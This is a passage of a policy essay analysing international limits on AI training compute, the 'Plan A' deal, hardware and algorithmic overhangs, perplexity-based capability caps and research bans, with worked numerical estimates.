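A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had published the weights, so no treaty could recall them. The limit is meant to prevent large modifications to these models, but it leaves some room for progress. By Khatri and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so a slightly more efficient version would fit under the limit. New models would start at a disadvantage, because if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, it takes about four years to make up for a hundredfold cut in compute. In the early years, developers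 might therefore gain more from post-training old models than from training new ones.

The treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, but the United States and China could jointly limit annual output to replacements and modest growth. The limit is meant to stop a country from building up chips and then leaving the treaty.

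Even with no new chips, there would be a large overhang from the first day. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and the chips used for them would still exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI models. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

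### What a hundredfold release is worth

Suppose the treaty collapses and developers go from 10^24 back to 10^26 FLOP. While the cap held, they adopted a new method whose gain over the old algorithm grows as C^0.3, about as steeply as the transformer's gain over the LSTM. If the gain was 3 at 10^24 FLOP, at 10^26 it will be:

3 × 100^0.3 ≈ 3 × 4 = 12

Effective compute, measured against the old algorithm, rises from 3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 400×. Larger runs contribute a factor of 100, and the method's growing advantage a factor of 4. The method's original 3× gain isn't part of the increase, because developers already had it.

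A government that relied on its experience with the old algorithm would expect the effect of 100 times more compute and get the effect of 400 times more. But the 400 figure assumes an exponent of 0.3, which is at the high end of what researchers have measured. If the gain grew as slowly as researchers estimate it does for mixture-of-experts models, the same increase in compute would have the effect of about 130 to 160 times more.

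Lifting the cap gradually doesn't change the total gain. Raising it about 100× is worth roughly 400×, whether in two tenfold steps worth about 20× each or four 3.2× steps worth about 4.5× each. Smaller steps give people time to study the models at each level and to stop if they find a problem. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The schedule only works if governments keep to it. If one withdraws suddenly, the size of its jump depends on the chips it can use, not on the agreed steps.

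### Lowering the cap as methods improve

A government could keep capability roughly constant by lowering a compute cap as fast as methods improve, but this would create the same overhang as a capability limit. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the cap would have to fall to 1/81 of its original level in four years. If the compute available from chips also grew 81-fold in that time, developers could increase the compute in their training runs 6,561-fold when the cap ended.

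The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately when delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country could block a lasting reduction.

Monitoring would also become harder, because the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall along with the cap to keep the same capability out of reach of unmonitored hardware. The table shows how soon the limit would fall to a single H100.

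| Efficiency gain per year | Time until the limit is one H100 |
|---|---|
| 1.13× | 23 years |
| 1.57× | 6 years |
| 3× | 2.5 years |
| 10× | 1.2 years |

Scher and colleagues use the 3× figure as one of their main reasons for restricting research. They warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think governments shouldn't monitor these computers even if they could.

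Forethought argues that scale dependence weakens this reason to ban research, because efficiency would grow more slowly than 3× a year under a fixed cap. A cap on runs would then hold capability down for longer than Scher and colleagues assumed. Over ten years, efficiency would grow about 59,000-fold at 3× a year, but about 90-fold at the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han found in small models.

Lowering a cap is more effective when the gains from better algorithms grow with scale, because each cut reduces both the size of training runs and the gains from those algorithms. If the gains grow as C^0.3, where C is training compute, a government can offset a ninefold improvement by cutting the limit 5.4-fold rather than ninefold.

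However, Scher and colleagues also favor restricting research because they worry about a sudden advance as large as the transformer, which could undermine the treaty with little warning, and about entirely different approaches to AI that need far less compute. A slower historical average is little evidence against either risk. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that architectural breakthroughs that work far below frontier compute have been rare. That is somewhat reassuring over a few years, but less so for a treaty that may have to last for decades.

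### Growing compute while slowing algorithms

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July, proposes nearly the reverse. It describes a scenario the group recommends rather than a forecast. In its "Plan A", the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Training runs grow from about 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, while the participating countries try to slow algorithmic progress.

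The deal limits hardware only loosely. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the scenario, production of computing hardware could grow at most 4× a year. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, and the participating countries would decide which were too dangerous to use. The two governments would raise a shared ceiling on capability, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI systems matched the best human experts.

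The plan favours compute over algorithms because governments can count and inspect chips, while an algorithm can't be recalled once it has spread. Larger models may also be safer than smaller, more sophisticated ones, because they can reach the same ability while reasoning in text that people can read. Publishing every algorithm would remove much of the reason to race for better ones, since no company could keep its discoveries secret.

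The group doesn't want progress to stop altogether. Alexander, who helped write parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the deal might collapse if it lasted too long, as arms-control treaties have. The group expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest could eventually become dangerous. Better chips and algorithms would also make cheating easier every year.

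Forethought thinks scale dependence makes this kind of restraint harder. Suppose researchers overlook a method at 10^26 FLOP because its gain is only 1.1×, which is easy to mistake for noise. If the gain grows as C^0.3, it will be about 70× at 10^32 FLOP, and even a careless test will reveal it. Some methods that did nothing at smaller scales may also become useful in larger runs. Researchers under Plan A would therefore find important algorithms more easily while being asked not to use them.

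Scale dependence does help Plan A in one way, by making leaked methods less useful to small secret projects. With the same exponent, a project whose training runs were 1.5% as large would get a little over a quarter of the gain.

### The jump if Plan A fails

Plan A could end in a much larger jump than a deal that limits hardware more strictly. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033 than if it broke down in 2030, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day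 in 2040.

A country that broke the deal could also start using every published algorithm that the others had banned. This overhang, in the fourth row of the first table, would add to the one from hardware.

These speeds are probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that compute isn't the only input and that some steps have to happen one after another. For example, more chips won't speed up an experiment that needs a week to show its result. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that speed may matter less than how much people have learned about alignment before the explosion starts, and a longer delay gives them more time.

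Plan A would deal with the overhang by making it unusable. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, and its chips would stop working without regular authorisation from the other side. Davidson doubts that this would be reliable. Even a few days' delay in detecting or responding to a violation could be too long. The plan also relies on destroying chip factories and robots, so governments would have to accept enormous economic losses, and a government that hesitated could lose its chance to act.

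Davidson leans toward freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Capability would still rise, but there would be few unused chips to release. Governments could add compute later if improving software proved too dangerous, but they would find it very hard to dismantle data centres already built. However, better software could leak to secret projects, and models might come to reason in ways people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but the argument for keeping options open seems strong while so much about scale dependence and verification is unknown.

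A milder rule would restrict how companies use their chips without limiting how many they have. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and only 20% for research and development. That would be easier to introduce than a freeze, but a company could increase its research compute fivefold as soon as the rule ended, and by more if it had bought chips in the meantime.

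### Limiting capability instead of compute

Some leading developers now propose limits on what models can do. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

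OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick a week earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes it as a shared measure called perplexity, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) adds that the limits would rest on it only in part. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and comes directly from the loss in pre-training:

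perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

Unlike a FLOP cap, a perplexity limit accounts for much algorithmic progress without anyone having to estimate its rate. If developers find a better architecture or better training text, the model's perplexity falls even if its training compute stays the same. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A perplexity limit may reduce this problem, because loss is easier to forecast than most abilities. Developers can extrapolate it from smaller runs.

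However, a small reduction in perplexity can require much more compute. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small transformers, going from 10.0 to 9.6 takes about three times as much. Companies would therefore have to agree on exactly which text to test and how to divide it into tokens.

Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes models capable. DeepSeek-V3 predicted ordinary text slightly worse than Llama 3.1 405B but solved far more competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can also make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text. Developers would want to score worse on this measure, and they could easily do so by making a model's predictions on test text slightly less accurate while leaving its useful abilities almost unchanged.

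A perplexity limit would probably push developers toward reinforcement learning, but it would also reduce what they gained from it. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models that predicted moves better before reinforcement learning also performed better after it. A perplexity limit would therefore slow one important source of progress without restricting others, much like a cap that counts only pre-training.

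Capability limits also create the largest overhang in the first table, because companies could keep buying chips and improving methods while waiting for permission to use them. The OpenAI proposal assumes that the limits will rise in steps. If the limits instead collapsed because one company stopped complying, that company could use years of accumulated hardware and research at once.

### Can governments restrict research?

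A research ban could prevent that accumulation, but it would be hard to enforce. The draft treaty would ban or closely supervise work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on methods that spread a training run across many small sites.

Much of this research needs little compute. Anyone could own 16 H100s without being monitored, and those would be more than enough to repeat the experiments behind the transformer. Of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, 24 took less than 10^22 FLOP, and the treaty requires no approval below that level. Limits on compute would therefore do little to enforce the ban, and governments would have to watch people instead.

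Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the group is small. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to frontier work. Governments could interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. The list of approved techniques would also reduce the incentive to invent a better method in secret, because the inventor couldn't legally use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape notice, particularly if they were working on a different approach to AI.

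Automated researchers make this harder. Scher and colleagues based their plan on the models of August 2025, and it was unclear whether those models could advance AI research much by themselves. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing many of the company's shorter research tasks unaided. The number of human experts is therefore a less reliable measure of how much secret research is possible. Inspectors would also have to check what existing models were doing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive than checking training.

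The AI Futures Project describes Plan S, a stricter alternative to Plan A in which research becomes illegal and so disreputable that progress slows at least tenfold. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues against this because it would take extensive AI-assisted surveillance, and because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be much less clear than it is for human cloning. More capable AI could help enforce the ban, but waiting until AI was good enough might delay the ban too long.

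Restricting research also raises objections of principle, and Scher and colleagues admit that it is normally a bad idea. They would allow work on specific applications, such as medicine and robotics, and they cite precedents. American law has restricted information about nuclear weapons since 1946, even when private citizens produce it. Biologists voluntarily gave up some dangerous genetic experiments in 1975. These cases show that restrictions are possible, but AI methods have far more ordinary uses than bomb designs. It's also unclear whether the nuclear rules are compatible with free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide.

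Secrecy could also make AI harder to govern. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that people can't understand what is happening with AI unless researchers can openly study and reproduce how companies train it. The essay supports Plan A's openness for that reason, but says the plan has no real procedure for deciding which methods to allow. A research ban needs such a procedure too. The draft treaty gives the task to a technical body, whose decisions the United States or China could veto. That body would have to judge, for example, whether a method for training a medical model with less compute would also work for a general model.
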